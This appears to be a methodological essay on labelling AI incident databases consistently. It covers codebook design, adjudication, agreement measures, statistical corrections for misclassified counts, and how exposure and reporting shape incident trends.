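Models can also overuse **default categories**. The base classifier in Lambros and Wilson's ranking never marked a record as out of scope, although about 38% of the records that the reviewer checked belonged to no category. It put too many records in a few popular categories, including misinformation and the disclosure of sensitive information. A newer set of models did better, but the best reported figure for finding out-of-scope records was only 49%. In a database of harms, this kind of error would make common categories look even more common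 and could hide new kinds of incident that the scheme doesn't cover.

**Clustered ratings** cause a similar problem on ordered scales. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that models may use only a narrow part of a scale. A model that rated every incident 3 out of 5 would never be more than two points off, but its weighted kappa would be zero because its ratings wouldn't distinguish mild incidents from severe ones. In the pilot, 43% of the errors on EU AI Act levels were too high and 57% too low. These figures combine all the models and prompts, so the near balance could come from one model consistently rating too high and another too low.

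A model can be highly self-consistent and still inaccurate, because self-consistency, like agreement between people, only sets an upper limit on accuracy. If Haiku's 69% means that all three runs matched in 69% of cases, at least one run was wrong in the other 31%, so its average accuracy could be at most about 90%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 98% for Opus. Haiku was the least consistent model in the pilot, but it was one of the three that most clearly beat the human baseline on severity.

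## What makes a scheme easier to apply, and when should disagreement be kept?

The best result in the MIT pilot came after the team clarified the model's instructions, and human annotators depend on written instructions too. A good codebook can remove a lot of disagreement, though most ways of doing so take time or sacrifice detail. Some disagreement is worth keeping because it shows that careful people judge a harm differently.

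### Definitions and examples

Library experiments give mixed evidence that defining every category raises agreement. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva built three versions of a vocabulary from the same 1,436 terms. The plain list only redirected synonyms to the preferred term. The standard thesaurus also showed how terms related to each other, and the third version added a definition to each term. Fifty-four students and nine professionals indexed three abstracts, each person using one version. The table shows average agreement by a relaxed form of Hooper's measure.

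| | Plain list | Standard thesaurus | Thesaurus with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 34.2% | 26.5% | 31.9% |
| Professionals | 55.7% | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Overall mean | 39.5% | 27.7% | 29.8% |

Students who had definitions agreed with each other more than students who didn't, while professionals who had them agreed less. Only three professionals used each version, so one unusual indexer would affect two of the three pairs. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva suggest that the professionals may have followed the definitions instead of their own earlier ideas. If so, the definitions may have disrupted a habit the professionals shared, and their lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean they indexed worse.

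In a 1998 experiment by Hudon, novices indexed twelve abstracts with or without definitions of the terms. Definitions didn't raise agreement on the full set of terms. On the main term, indexers with definitions agreed more than those without for seven of the twelve abstracts, but chance alone would produce a result at least that high 39% of the time.

The plain list may have done best because a hierarchy gives indexers more terms to hesitate between. An incident scheme is much shorter, so definitions could help more there. But a definition usually describes a typical case, and annotators mostly disagree about cases near the boundary. Annotators need examples just inside and just outside each category, with the reason each one belongs or doesn't.

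Jiao and colleagues give reasons for their coding decisions in their study of incidents involving children. In one incident, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded the harm as a loss of rights instead of physical harm because nobody suffered a bodily injury. An annotator who has read that example can apply the same reasoning to a wrongful arrest.

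The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) strongly encourages guidance or examples, but no study appears to have tested how much these improve agreement between annotators classifying AI incidents. Guidance and examples also make the codebook longer, and annotators may copy the label of the most similar example without checking whether the reason for that label applies to the new incident.

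### Suggesting terms to annotators

Software can also narrow the choice by suggesting terms. HIVE (Helping Interdisciplinary Vocabulary Engineering) reads a document and proposes terms from several controlled vocabularies. In *HIVEing*, White, Willis and Greenberg (2014) asked information professionals to describe a scientific abstract both in their own keywords and with HIVE's help. Consistency was 22% higher with HIVE by Rolling's measure and 25% higher by Hooper's.

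Participants with HIVE used fixed vocabularies and also saw suggestions, so two things changed at once. A fixed vocabulary prevents disagreements over synonyms, such as "car" and "automobile". Shared suggestions can also raise agreement by leading everyone to overlook a topic that the software missed. *The HIVE Impact*, White, Willis and Greenberg's 2012 poster on the same 31-person study, cautions that consistency alone doesn't measure quality. Participants also had trouble with words that have several meanings and with choosing between vocabularies.

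An incident database could have annotators choose their labels before they see the software's suggestions, and store both their first and final answers. This would take longer but would show how often annotators changed their labels after seeing the suggestions.

### Smaller questions in a fixed order

The question "how serious was the AI harm?" combines several decisions. In CSET's codebook, which the AI Incident Database publishes, annotators first answer questions about the four elements of AI harm: the harm, the AI system, the link between them and the harmed entity. They then use those answers to choose the harm level. If two annotators choose different levels, they can find the question they answered differently.

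A fixed order also helps when several answers could be correct. Atherton and McGregor list six possible dates for an incident in order of preference, from the date of the harmful event to the publication date of the main source. Allmendinger and colleagues use the date the harm began if the records report it, and otherwise the date in the database. Either rule works only if annotators also record which kind of date they used, because a lawsuit may come years after the harm.

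A yes-or-no question can still be hard to answer consistently when annotators have to judge what might have happened. Jiao and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of only 0.58 on a flag for cases where the reports couldn't confirm the full harm but a worse outcome was plausible.

Adding questions also creates more opportunities for mistakes in the wording. Trying the scheme on a few records would probably have revealed the contradiction in CSET's field on tests in operational conditions.

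### Several tags or one, and how many levels?

*Indexing consistency in Information Science Abstracts* (Sievert and Andrews, 1991) found that indexers agreed most on terms from a small controlled vocabulary. Agreement seemed to fall as they assigned more terms to an article. These findings favour a short list and few tags, but allowing only one tag discards information and forces annotators to choose a main harm. Jiao and colleagues recorded one harm to the individual and one to the wider population for each incident. If the handcuffed student also suffered lasting distress, their counts of individual harm would miss it.

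With a checklist, annotators avoid that choice by marking yes or no for every type of harm. They are less likely to forget a harm, and analysts can calculate agreement on each type. But with ten types and 1,600 records, each annotator has to make 16,000 decisions.

Using fewer categories or severity levels also makes agreement easier, but it records less about each incident. Jiao and colleagues' annotators had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use. Merging the two would remove those disagreements, but readers could no longer distinguish a careless teacher from a blackmailer. Designers should drop a distinction only if no reader needs it. If readers need it but agreement is still low, annotators can keep the detailed labels, since software can merge them later for published charts but can't split labels that were recorded as one.

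### Missing, unknown and inferred facts

Blank fields are ambiguous in every facet, so the codebook needs separate values:

- **Not reported**: the annotator checked, and the sources don't give the fact.
- **Unknown**: the sources contradict each other or say that nobody has established the fact.
- **Not applicable**: the question doesn't arise, such as the amount of money involved when nobody asked for any.

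CSET's "maybe" can cover both missing information and an unclear case, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's "negligible" covers both very small harms and unreported ones. Jiao and colleagues treated missing information separately. They couldn't assign an individual harm to 112 of their 1,331 incidents, so they excluded those from the individual-harm count but kept them in the dataset.

Separating "unknown" from "not reported" gives annotators another way to disagree, because one may choose the first where another chooses the second. Annotators may also use these values to avoid a difficult search. CSET discourages this by asking annotators for a short explanation when they mark a harm level unclear or leave it blank.

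Annotators should also mark whether each label is stated in a source or inferred from it. Pittaras and McGregor use the marks "known" and "potential", but annotators may differ in how sure they need to be before choosing "known". Annotators could more easily apply a rule that a label counts as "stated" only if they can point to a sentence that says it. Pittaras and McGregor already have annotators link each label to a passage and explain their reasoning, so others can check the inference.

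This kind of detail can become excessive. The MIT tracker stores direct, indirect and inferred severity separately for ten types of harm, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). That makes 30 ratings per incident, or 44,940 for 1,498 incidents. Software can produce that many ratings, but human annotators would need a simpler way to record severity.

### Rewriting the rule for the stopped payment

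Numerical criteria leave less room for interpretation than words such as "minor", but they don't guarantee agreement. The MIT severity scale has "quantifiable criteria", yet the pilot's two reviewers often disagreed on severity. Numbers can also leave out differences that matter. For example, CSET's count of injuries doesn't distinguish a lost limb from a scraped elbow.

An earlier CSET severity scale, on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, has a level for "minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied". Suppose a cloned voice persuades a customer to transfer $8,000 and a bank employee stops the payment. One annotator might choose this level because the bank solved the problem. Another might choose a higher one because the customer nearly lost $8,000, and a third might say that no financial harm occurred.

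The rule could instead ask about events that the sources are likely to describe:

1. Did the caller ask for money? If not, record "no financial harm" and stop.
2. Did money leave an account? If so, record "happened", even if the bank later returned it, and go to step 4.
3. If no money left, had the customer agreed to pay or started a transfer? If so, record "nearly happened", whoever stopped the payment. If not, record "no financial harm" and stop.
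4. Copy the amount and currency from the source. Use the amount that left the account or, for a near harm, the amount the customer agreed to send. Name the account holder as the affected party.

The annotator records "not reported" if the sources don't answer a question and "unknown" if they contradict each other. Software sorts amounts that left an account into five levels: under $1,000, under $10,000, under $100,000, under $1 million, and $1 million or more.

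| What the sources say | Status | Amount | Severity of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank employee stops an $8,000 transfer | Nearly happened | $8,000 | None |
| The customer hangs up without agreeing to pay | No financial harm | Not applicable | None |
| $8,000 leaves the account and the bank refunds it | Happened | $8,000 | 2 |
| The customer loses savings, but no source gives a figure | Happened | Not reported | Not reported |
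| The customer says $8,000 left the account, but the bank denies it | Unknown | $8,000 | Unknown |

Annotators could probably apply this rule consistently, because they no longer have to judge what is minor or easily remedied. But it gives an $8,000 loss the same severity whether the loss ruins a family or barely affects it. The top level is also so broad that a $25.6 million AI-assisted scam, mentioned in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, would get the same severity as a $1 million loss. The database should therefore record the amounts as well as the levels.

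### A working cycle

Designers can find out whether a rule works by having people use it. A practical cycle has six steps:

1. **Draft** the codebook using a varied set of records.
2. **Double-code** a new sample. After some practice, two annotators label the same records without conferring.
3. **Analyse** every disagreement. Calculate agreement before any discussion, then ask both annotators which passage and rule they relied on.
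4. **Revise** the codebook, add useful disputed cases as examples, and give the new version a number.
5. **Test** it on fresh records. Annotators may remember the old ones, and the new rules were written to fit them. The MIT prompt revision had a similar weakness.
6. **Audit** regular work. A second annotator relabels a small random sample every month without seeing the existing labels.

*ARIA Annotation*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes a similar process for the agency's ARIA programme. Annotators receive training, apply the scheme and give feedback, and then a second level of review checks quality. Documentation continues throughout.

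For the third step, it helps to compare more than the final labels. In *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment* (Iivonen, 1990), agreement between indexers differed clearly depending on whether the comparison used terms, concepts or aspects. If two annotators both notice that a caller copied someone's voice but file it under different categories, they need a clearer rule about categories. If one of them missed the copying, a prompt to look for it would help more.

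Training can hide problems in a codebook. Annotators who practise together may settle doubtful cases in conversation and agree well afterwards, even if the written rules are still vague. At least one tester should therefore work from the codebook alone. If that person agrees with the others much less than they agree with each other, the others are probably using some rules that aren't in the codebook.

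### Adjudication should not erase the original labels

Adjudication settles disagreements through discussion or a third person's decision, giving each record one final label that analysts can count. The database should also keep the original labels, because analysts need them to calculate how often the annotators agreed.

Suppose two annotators decide whether each of 100 scams violated someone's privacy. Both say yes to 40, and only one says yes to another 20. If the adjudicator accepts all 20, the published total is 60. Readers who see only the final labels can't tell that the annotators disagreed about a third of those 60 cases. The original labels would show that disagreement and let someone revisit the 20 cases if the adjudicator had misunderstood the rule.

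Keeping annotators' original labels can also make agreement estimates more precise. In Jiao and colleagues' study, two team members independently labelled all the incidents remaining after a pilot, but the agreement figures come from a random sample of 150. If the team kept the original labels, it could calculate agreement on nearly all 1,331 incidents, with confidence intervals about a third as wide.

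Annotations of AIAAIC's incidents show how to store this information. According to *AI Harmonics* (2025), each annotation has a date and time, an annotator ID, the people affected, the type of harm, whether the harm was actual or potential, and optional notes. A database could add the codebook version, the passage that supports the label, and a separate entry for the adjudicator's decision. Pseudonyms would let analysts follow one annotator's labels without the database publishing that person's name.

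### Cooper's objection

High agreement can make a scheme look better than it is. Cooper (1969), in *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?*, used a counterexample to show that two hypotheses linking agreement between indexers to the quality of their indexing were both false. Cooper concluded that consistency scores would be of little use for judging quality until someone had worked out how they relate to successful retrieval.

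Hjørland (2006) notes in *Consistency in Knowledge Organization* that indexers who rely too much on titles can produce consistent but bad indexing. The same could happen with incidents. If every headline about a cloned voice uses the word "scam", annotators who read only headlines will agree on fraud and miss the privacy violation against the relative whose voice was cloned.

Agreement and quality can still be related despite Cooper's counterexample. Some library research has found that people can retrieve consistently indexed documents more easily. Random labels can't be useful, so some agreement is necessary. But it is a mistake to keep changing a scheme to raise agreement without checking whether the labels still answer readers' questions. *Indexing theory* similarly argues that indexing should serve the goal of the information system rather than the indexer's own interests.

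Designers can check whether a scheme is useful by giving readers a task, such as finding all the cases in which a bank stopped an AI-assisted scam. If a revised scheme raises agreement among annotators but readers find fewer of those cases, the revision has probably removed something readers needed.

### When people disagree for good reasons

Even a clear and useful category can divide careful annotators. Suppose the caller copied the relative's voice from a public video. One annotator may call this a privacy violation because the relative never agreed to it. Another may say that a voice in a public video isn't private, and that the relative suffered a different wrong. They agree on what happened, so reading the news reports more closely won't resolve the disagreement.

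Answers may also differ between countries. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against applying one country's assumptions about privacy, dignity or speech everywhere, and advise them to use local reporting. Annotators from the same country might agree easily because they share those assumptions.

People who label AI-generated images for safety often give moral, emotional and contextual reasons that the safety categories leave out. The guidelines can influence which images annotators flag and how they justify their choices. Keeping only the majority label discards this information, so some datasets of harmful text publish each annotator's answer (yes, maybe or no).

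The AI Incident Database has supported several perspectives since it launched its first taxonomy. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) wrote that the database doesn't offer "one canonical source of truth". According to the database, other organisations may disagree with CSET about whether an incident is AI harm.

Hosting several taxonomies preserves disagreements between the organisations that write them, but the database must also keep individual labels to preserve disagreements between two people using the same taxonomy. Even with those labels, two people are too few to show how widely a view is held. If 20% of potential annotators hold a minority view, two chosen at random will disagree 32% of the time, compared with 50% if opinion is evenly divided. A single disagreement could arise in either case, so questions about contested harms need more annotators, chosen from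 relevant groups.

### Faulty rule or real difference?

Designers can use the discussion of each disagreement to find its cause. Otherwise, they could excuse a badly written rule by calling every disagreement a difference of perspective.

| What the discussion reveals | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator missed a fact | A second article says the bank stopped the payment | Correct the final label |
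| The sources lack the fact | No article says whether money left the account | Record "not reported" |
| The annotators understood a word differently | Only one counted refunded money as a loss | Rewrite the rule and test it on fresh records |
| They agree on the facts and the wording but judge the harm differently | They disagree about copying a voice from a public video | Keep both labels and the reasons |

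A short test can help show whether two annotators disagree because they hold different views or because a reading of the rule is unclear. Each annotator explains how they read the rule, then uses the other's explanation to predict the other's labels on ten new records. If the predictions are mostly right, the annotators understand each other and probably hold different views. If the predictions are often wrong, at least one reading is still unclear, and the codebook needs work.

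Agreement can rise after a revision even if the old rule wasn't faulty. If a new rule said that copying a voice always violates privacy, annotators who follow it would agree, including those who think the rule is wrong. The designers should ask annotators whether the new wording expresses what they already meant. If some say they are only following the rule, it is a convention. A database may still need a convention to produce a single total, but its designers should disclose it and publish the original split between annotators.

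Jiao and colleagues call the boundaries that gave their annotators the most trouble "inherently contested". That may be partly true, but some of the disagreements could have simpler causes. Annotators may confuse improper use with malicious use because the reports don't reveal what the user intended. They also had trouble distinguishing violations of contextual norms from failures to comply with governance rules. An incident can involve both, but the scheme allows only one main failure. Before concluding that the annotators hold different views, it would be worth testing an "intent not reported" value and an option to record two failures.

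## How does disagreement distort counts and trends?

When two annotators disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but their total may still be right. Annotators can leave out records that belong in a category, which lowers its count, or include records that don't belong, which raises it. Sensitivity measures how well they avoid the first mistake and specificity how well they avoid the second. The share of records that a chart shows for a category depends on both:

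observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

AIID held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper. Suppose 2% of them, about 29, involved harm to an election, and annotators identify these with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. They find 26 of the 29, but they also wrongly add 5% of the other 1,431 incidents, which is about 72. Although they label 95% of all the incidents correctly, they count 98 election incidents, or 6.7% of the database, and nearly three-quarters of those don't belong in the category.

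False positives, or records wrongly added to a category, cause most of the error in rare categories because there are so many non-members to mislabel. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about rare kinds of banned content on online platforms. In the election example, raising sensitivity to 1.00 would move the count from 98 to 101, further from the true count. Raising specificity to 0.99 instead would lower it to 41.

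With the original error rates, the formula gives these results:

| True share | Observed share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 60% | 56% |

Categories with less than a third of the records look too large, and bigger ones look too small. The first row shows the risk for very small categories. In its earlier release, the MIT AI Risk Repository classified 3% of incidents at the EU AI Act's "unacceptable" level. A model with a specificity of 0.97 could produce that figure even if the database contained no such incidents, and a pilot with ten incidents is too small to rule this out.

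### When mistakes cancel out

A total is right whenever annotators wrongly leave out as many records as they wrongly add. Suppose 40 of 100 incidents involve financial loss, and an annotator misses ten of them and wrongly adds ten others. The total is still 40, but only 80 of the 100 labels are right, and their kappa with the correct labels is 0.58. The election annotators with a specificity of 0.99 do better on both measures, with about 99% of labels right and a kappa of 0.75, but their total is 39% too high.

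Agreement scores therefore can't show how far off a total is. Readers also need the number of mistakes in each direction. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports these counts for a language model that judged whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. The model made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out, so the overall rate changed by only 4 percentage points.

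Relying on such a balance would be risky. Some individual records are still wrong, and the balance depends on the true share staying the same. If financial losses fell from 40% of incidents to 20%, the annotator whose reported share had been exactly right would report 28%.

### False trends and hidden ones

Stable error rates make real changes look smaller. If the true share of election incidents falls from 4% to 2%, the share reported by annotators with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 will fall from 8.4% to 6.7%. The reported share falls by only a fifth, although the true share has halved. In percentage points, the observed change is the true change multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 here.

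Changing error rates can create a false trend. Suppose the true share stays at 2%, but a new annotator has the same sensitivity and a specificity of 0.98. The observed share falls from 6.7% to 3.8%. A reader might attribute this fall of more than 40% to a new election law, when the database's operators had only hired a more careful person or switched to a better model.

Changing a model's instructions can have the same effect. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication of 37 annotation tasks in which a few rewordings of the prompt could make any result statistically significant. An analyst who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the clearest trend could therefore find almost any trend.

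Even with the same annotator and prompt, a category's count can rise because the rest of the database is growing. If there are 20 election incidents every year while the total number of new records rises from 500 to 1,000, the observed count of election incidents rises from 42 to 67, and all 25 extra cases are false positives from other categories.

Large changes in common categories are harder to explain by mislabelling. In the earlier MIT release, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those reported in 2025. If the model's error rates were stable, they would have shrunk that gap, so the true difference would be larger than 22 points. Mislabelling alone could produce the gap only if the error rates differed greatly between the 2025 incidents and earlier ones. If misuse did not really increase, a change in which incidents reach the database seems a more likely explanation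 than mislabelling.

### Several categories at once

When annotators choose among several categories, one category's false positives are another's missed cases. A **misclassification matrix**, also called a confusion matrix, records where the incidents in each true category end up. In this invented example, each incident belongs to exactly one of three categories:

| True category | Labelled fraud | Labelled privacy | Labelled system failure |
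|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Privacy | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| System failure | 0% | 5% | 95% |

To get the observed share of a category, an analyst multiplies each true share by the matching percentage in that category's column and adds the results. Suppose the true shares in the first year are 40% fraud, 10% privacy and 50% system failure. The observed privacy share is 0.40 × 15% + 0.10 × 70% + 0.50 × 5% = 15.5%. In the second year, fraud rises to 70% and system failure falls to 20%. Privacy stays at 10%, but its observed share rises to 18.5%.

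Privacy incidents appear to become more common because fraud makes up a larger share of the other records in the second year, and annotators mistake fraud for privacy more often than they mistake system failures for it. This lowers specificity for privacy from about 0.91 to 0.87, even though the annotators and their confusion matrix are the same in both years. An analyst who applied the first year's specificity to the second year would therefore misestimate how common privacy incidents were.

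### Comparing groups

Annotators may also make more mistakes with some groups of records than with others. For example, they may miss details in translated articles. Suppose fraud makes up 10% of incidents reported in English and 12% of those reported in other languages. Suppose also that annotators identify fraud with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 in the English reports, and 0.60 and 0.98 in the others. They would label 11.7% of the English-language incidents and 9.0% of the others as fraud, which reverses the true order.

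Using the English error rates to correct both groups makes the comparison worse. The correction gives the right share for English, 10%, but reduces the other group's share to 6.9%, so the gap, which was already in the wrong direction, grows from 2.7 points to 3.1.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of reversal in real data. Two language models answered biology questions, and other models judged whether the answers were right. One judge had a sensitivity + specificity − 1 of 0.38 for the first model's answers but only 0.09 for the second's, barely better than guessing. In one comparison, a shared correction gave a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each group before assuming they are the same, although this adds back some of the work that a shared correction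 saves.

### Correcting a total with known error rates

If analysts know the sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the first formula for the true share. The result is the **Rogan-Gladen estimator**, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the election incidents, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, the correct 2%. With several categories, analysts can make the same correction by inverting the misclassification matrix. With the matrix above and the second year's observed shares, this recovers the 10% for privacy exactly.

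Nobody knows the error rates exactly, and small mistakes in them can greatly change the estimated share of a rare category. If the observed share is 6.7% and sensitivity is 0.90, an assumed specificity of 0.94 gives a true share of 0.8%, while 0.96 gives 3.1%. To tell those two specificities apart, researchers would need expert labels for many hundreds of incidents outside the category. Matrix inversion needs even more evidence, because a matrix for the 24 MIT subdomains has 552 separate error rates, and most of them would be estimated from a handful of records or none.

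*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. Of 225 pregnant women given a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

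The estimator can also return impossible values. If the observed share is 4% and an analyst assumes a specificity of 0.95, the corrected share is −1.2%. A negative share can occur because the assumed error rates are wrong for this database or because there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the specificity for one catalogue from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

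Even precise error rates have to be measured on records like those in the database. Annotators who worked from clear summaries in a test will probably do worse on contradictory news reports. If researchers deliberately included more rare cases in the test, they also have to weight the records before calculating error rates.

When analysts can defend only minimum values for sensitivity and specificity, they can report a range for the true share. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) derives the limits of that range. If sensitivity is at least 0.90 and specificity at least 0.95, an observed share of 6.7% is compatible with any true share from 1.8% to 7.4%. The machine labels on their own therefore leave a wide range of possible counts, from 26 to 109 of the 1,460 records.

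### Can repeated labels reveal who is wrong?

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate error rates without expert labels, originally to work out patients' true answers from conflicting records. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes their model as widely used for combining labels from many people. The model gives each annotator a separate misclassification matrix. The software can start with the majority label for every record and estimate from those labels how often each annotator errs. It then recalculates the probable category of every record, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

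Estimating the true share of yes cases and each annotator's error rates from yes-or-no labels takes at least three annotators. Two annotators can produce four patterns of answers, whose shares provide three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns, the true share and two error rates per person. Three annotators can produce eight patterns, which provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three annotators are enough if their labels are informative and their mistakes are independent.

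Language models rarely meet the second condition. If three models all label a stopped payment as money lost, the method will count their agreement as evidence that they are accurate. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three annotators in which ignoring shared mistakes can lead to the wrong label with near-certainty, even when every annotator's individual error rates are correct. Chen and colleagues prove that without independence or outside evidence of accuracy, the models' labels are compatible with any true share from 0% to 100%, and adding more models doesn't narrow that range.

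The method also assumes that every record has one correct category. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two datasets of safety ratings on which raters had disagreed. The method was more than 99% confident about 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. If the raters disagreed because they held different views of what is safe, that confidence hides their disagreement. The method is best suited to annotators who work separately and answer factual questions, such as whether money left an account.

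### Correcting machine labels with an expert sample

A database that uses a language model can have experts label a random sample of the same records. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) combines the two sets of labels, using the sample to measure the model's average error and subtracting it from the total. For the share of a category, the calculation is short:

corrected share = machine share of all records + (experts' count − machine's count) / sample size

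Suppose the model puts 6.7% of the 1,460 records under election harm. In a random sample of 300, experts find 6 cases and the model finds 19. The corrected share is 6.7% + (6 − 19)/300 = 2.4%, or about 35 records. The analyst doesn't have to know the model's sensitivity or specificity, or assume that its mistakes are independent of anything. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

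The uncertainty depends on how many records the experts and the model disagree about. If the model found five of the experts' six cases and wrongly added 14 others, they disagree on 15 records, and the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. The experts' sample alone, 6 out of 300, gives an estimate of 2.0% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so adding the model's labels makes the result less precise.

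Song and colleagues explain that machine labels help only if they follow the expert labels closely enough to make up for the variation they add. Labels from a model with 14 false positives and five correct cases don't. *PPI++* (2023) solves the problem by choosing how much weight to give the machine labels, and here the best weight is about a quarter.

| Method | Estimated share | Approximate 95% interval |
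|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 2.4% | 0.2% to 4.6% |
| Expert sample alone | 2.0% | 0.6% to 3.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 2.1% | 0.8% to 3.4% |

These intervals are rough because there are only six true cases. Even with the best weight, the 1,460 machine labels improve the estimate only about as much as having experts label 75 more records.

The machine labels are more useful for deciding which records the experts should read. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced **design-based supervised learning**, which lets analysts give some records a higher chance of expert review than others, as long as every chance is known and above zero. A correction to the label of a record that had a 15% chance of selection counts for 1/0.15, or about 6.7, records.

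The same 300 expert labels could then cover all 98 records that the model put under election harm and a random 202 of the other 1,362. If the experts confirm 26 of the 98 and find no cases among the 202, the database contains at least 26 election incidents and probably no more than about 46, or 1.8% to 3.2% of all records. That range is about half as wide as the one from a simple random sample.

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 17 sets of texts that a language model had labelled, with expert labels for 100 texts in each set. On a misinformation task, the model was right 77.6% of the time, but the share calculated from its raw labels was off by 9 percentage points. The 95% intervals calculated from those labels contained the true share less than 1% of the time. After correction, the average bias was close to zero and the intervals contained the true share 96% of the time. The typical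 error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone, so the machine labels again added only a little precision.

Both methods fail if the experts read only the records that seem doubtful, because the model's mistakes on those records don't represent its mistakes elsewhere. The experts also can't reuse records from prompt tuning, such as the ten incidents in the MIT pilot. Song and colleagues call such reuse double-dipping. The model will look better on those records than on new ones, so the correction will be too small.

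Correcting a trend requires a new sample for every period, since the model's error rates may change along with the incidents. With simple random samples of 300 records a year, a true fall from 4% to 2% would usually be too small to distinguish from chance, and detecting it 80% of the time would require about 1,100 expert labels each year. AIID added 148 records in three months of 2026. At that pace, its experts would have to read every new record, and even then the yearly numbers would be small.

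### When the experts disagree

An expert sample corrects the machine's share towards what the experts would have found if they had read everything, so if the experts are wrong, the corrected share will be wrong too. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate expert labels, which may not be possible for every task.

Suppose a second expert reads the same 300 records and finds 12 election incidents where the first found 6. The corrected share would then be 4.4% instead of 2.4%. The interval calculated from the first expert's labels accounts only for sampling error, not for this disagreement between experts.

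If the experts still make mistakes after discussing their disagreements, analysts can treat the experts as imperfect too. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers the similar problem of estimating how common a disease is when no test is fully accurate. Its models require assumptions about each test's errors, so they have the same difficulties as the Dawid-Skene method.

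Xu and colleagues try to separate the model's mistakes from ambiguity in the task. A second pair of people labels the records independently of those who set the standard. Xu and colleagues then attribute part of the model's error to the task, based on how often the second pair also departs from the standard. The idea is sensible, but the formula is hard to justify. If the people and the model are each one level off on 20% of the records, the formula attributes only half of the model's errors to the task, though the task could equally well explain all of them.

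When experts agree on the facts but judge the harm differently, there may be no single true share of incidents in a category. The database can then publish a corrected share for each definition, such as 2.4% under a narrow definition of election harm and 4.4% under a broad one. Readers can use the definition that suits their question, and they can trust a trend more if it appears under both.

### What correct labels still leave out

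Perfect labels would give an accurate count of the incidents in a database, but the count could still rise without AI becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues separate three influences, which multiply together:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the database

Exposure is the opportunity for harm, such as the number of miles driven or conversations held. The last term depends on six steps. Somebody has to notice the harm and recognise that AI was involved, a record has to survive, and the record has to reach someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If each step lets through 70% of cases, only 12% of harms enter the database. If journalists get better at recognising AI and that step lets through 90%, the count rises by 29% with no additional harm.

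A dramatic failure of an American chatbot can pass through every step in a day, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never get past the second step. The count can also depend on a small number of volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of AIID's 5,866 submissions, an average of 40 each. If a few of the most active lost interest, the count could fall. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to treat a country or industry as free of incidents just because AIID has no records about it.

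Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals, because stable biases cancel out when analysts compare two periods. This works for under-reporting, since if a database always captures 12% of harms, the number of records will double when the number of harms doubles. But it doesn't work for false positives, which add to the count instead of multiplying it, as in the fall from 8.4% to 6.7%. False positives also mean that a database doesn't always provide the "hard lower bound" on harm that they describe. If only 29 of 98 recorded election incidents are real, 98 is not a hard lower bound. The true total might still exceed 98, but only because so many harms go unreported.

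They estimated exposure for several kinds of harm. Two of the cases show how much it can matter:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents involving self-driving cars | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9-fold |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | 3.3-fold |
| Incidents per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | Down by about 40% |
| Conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
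| Conversations in which the chatbot's response was harmful | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Share of conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by nearly half |

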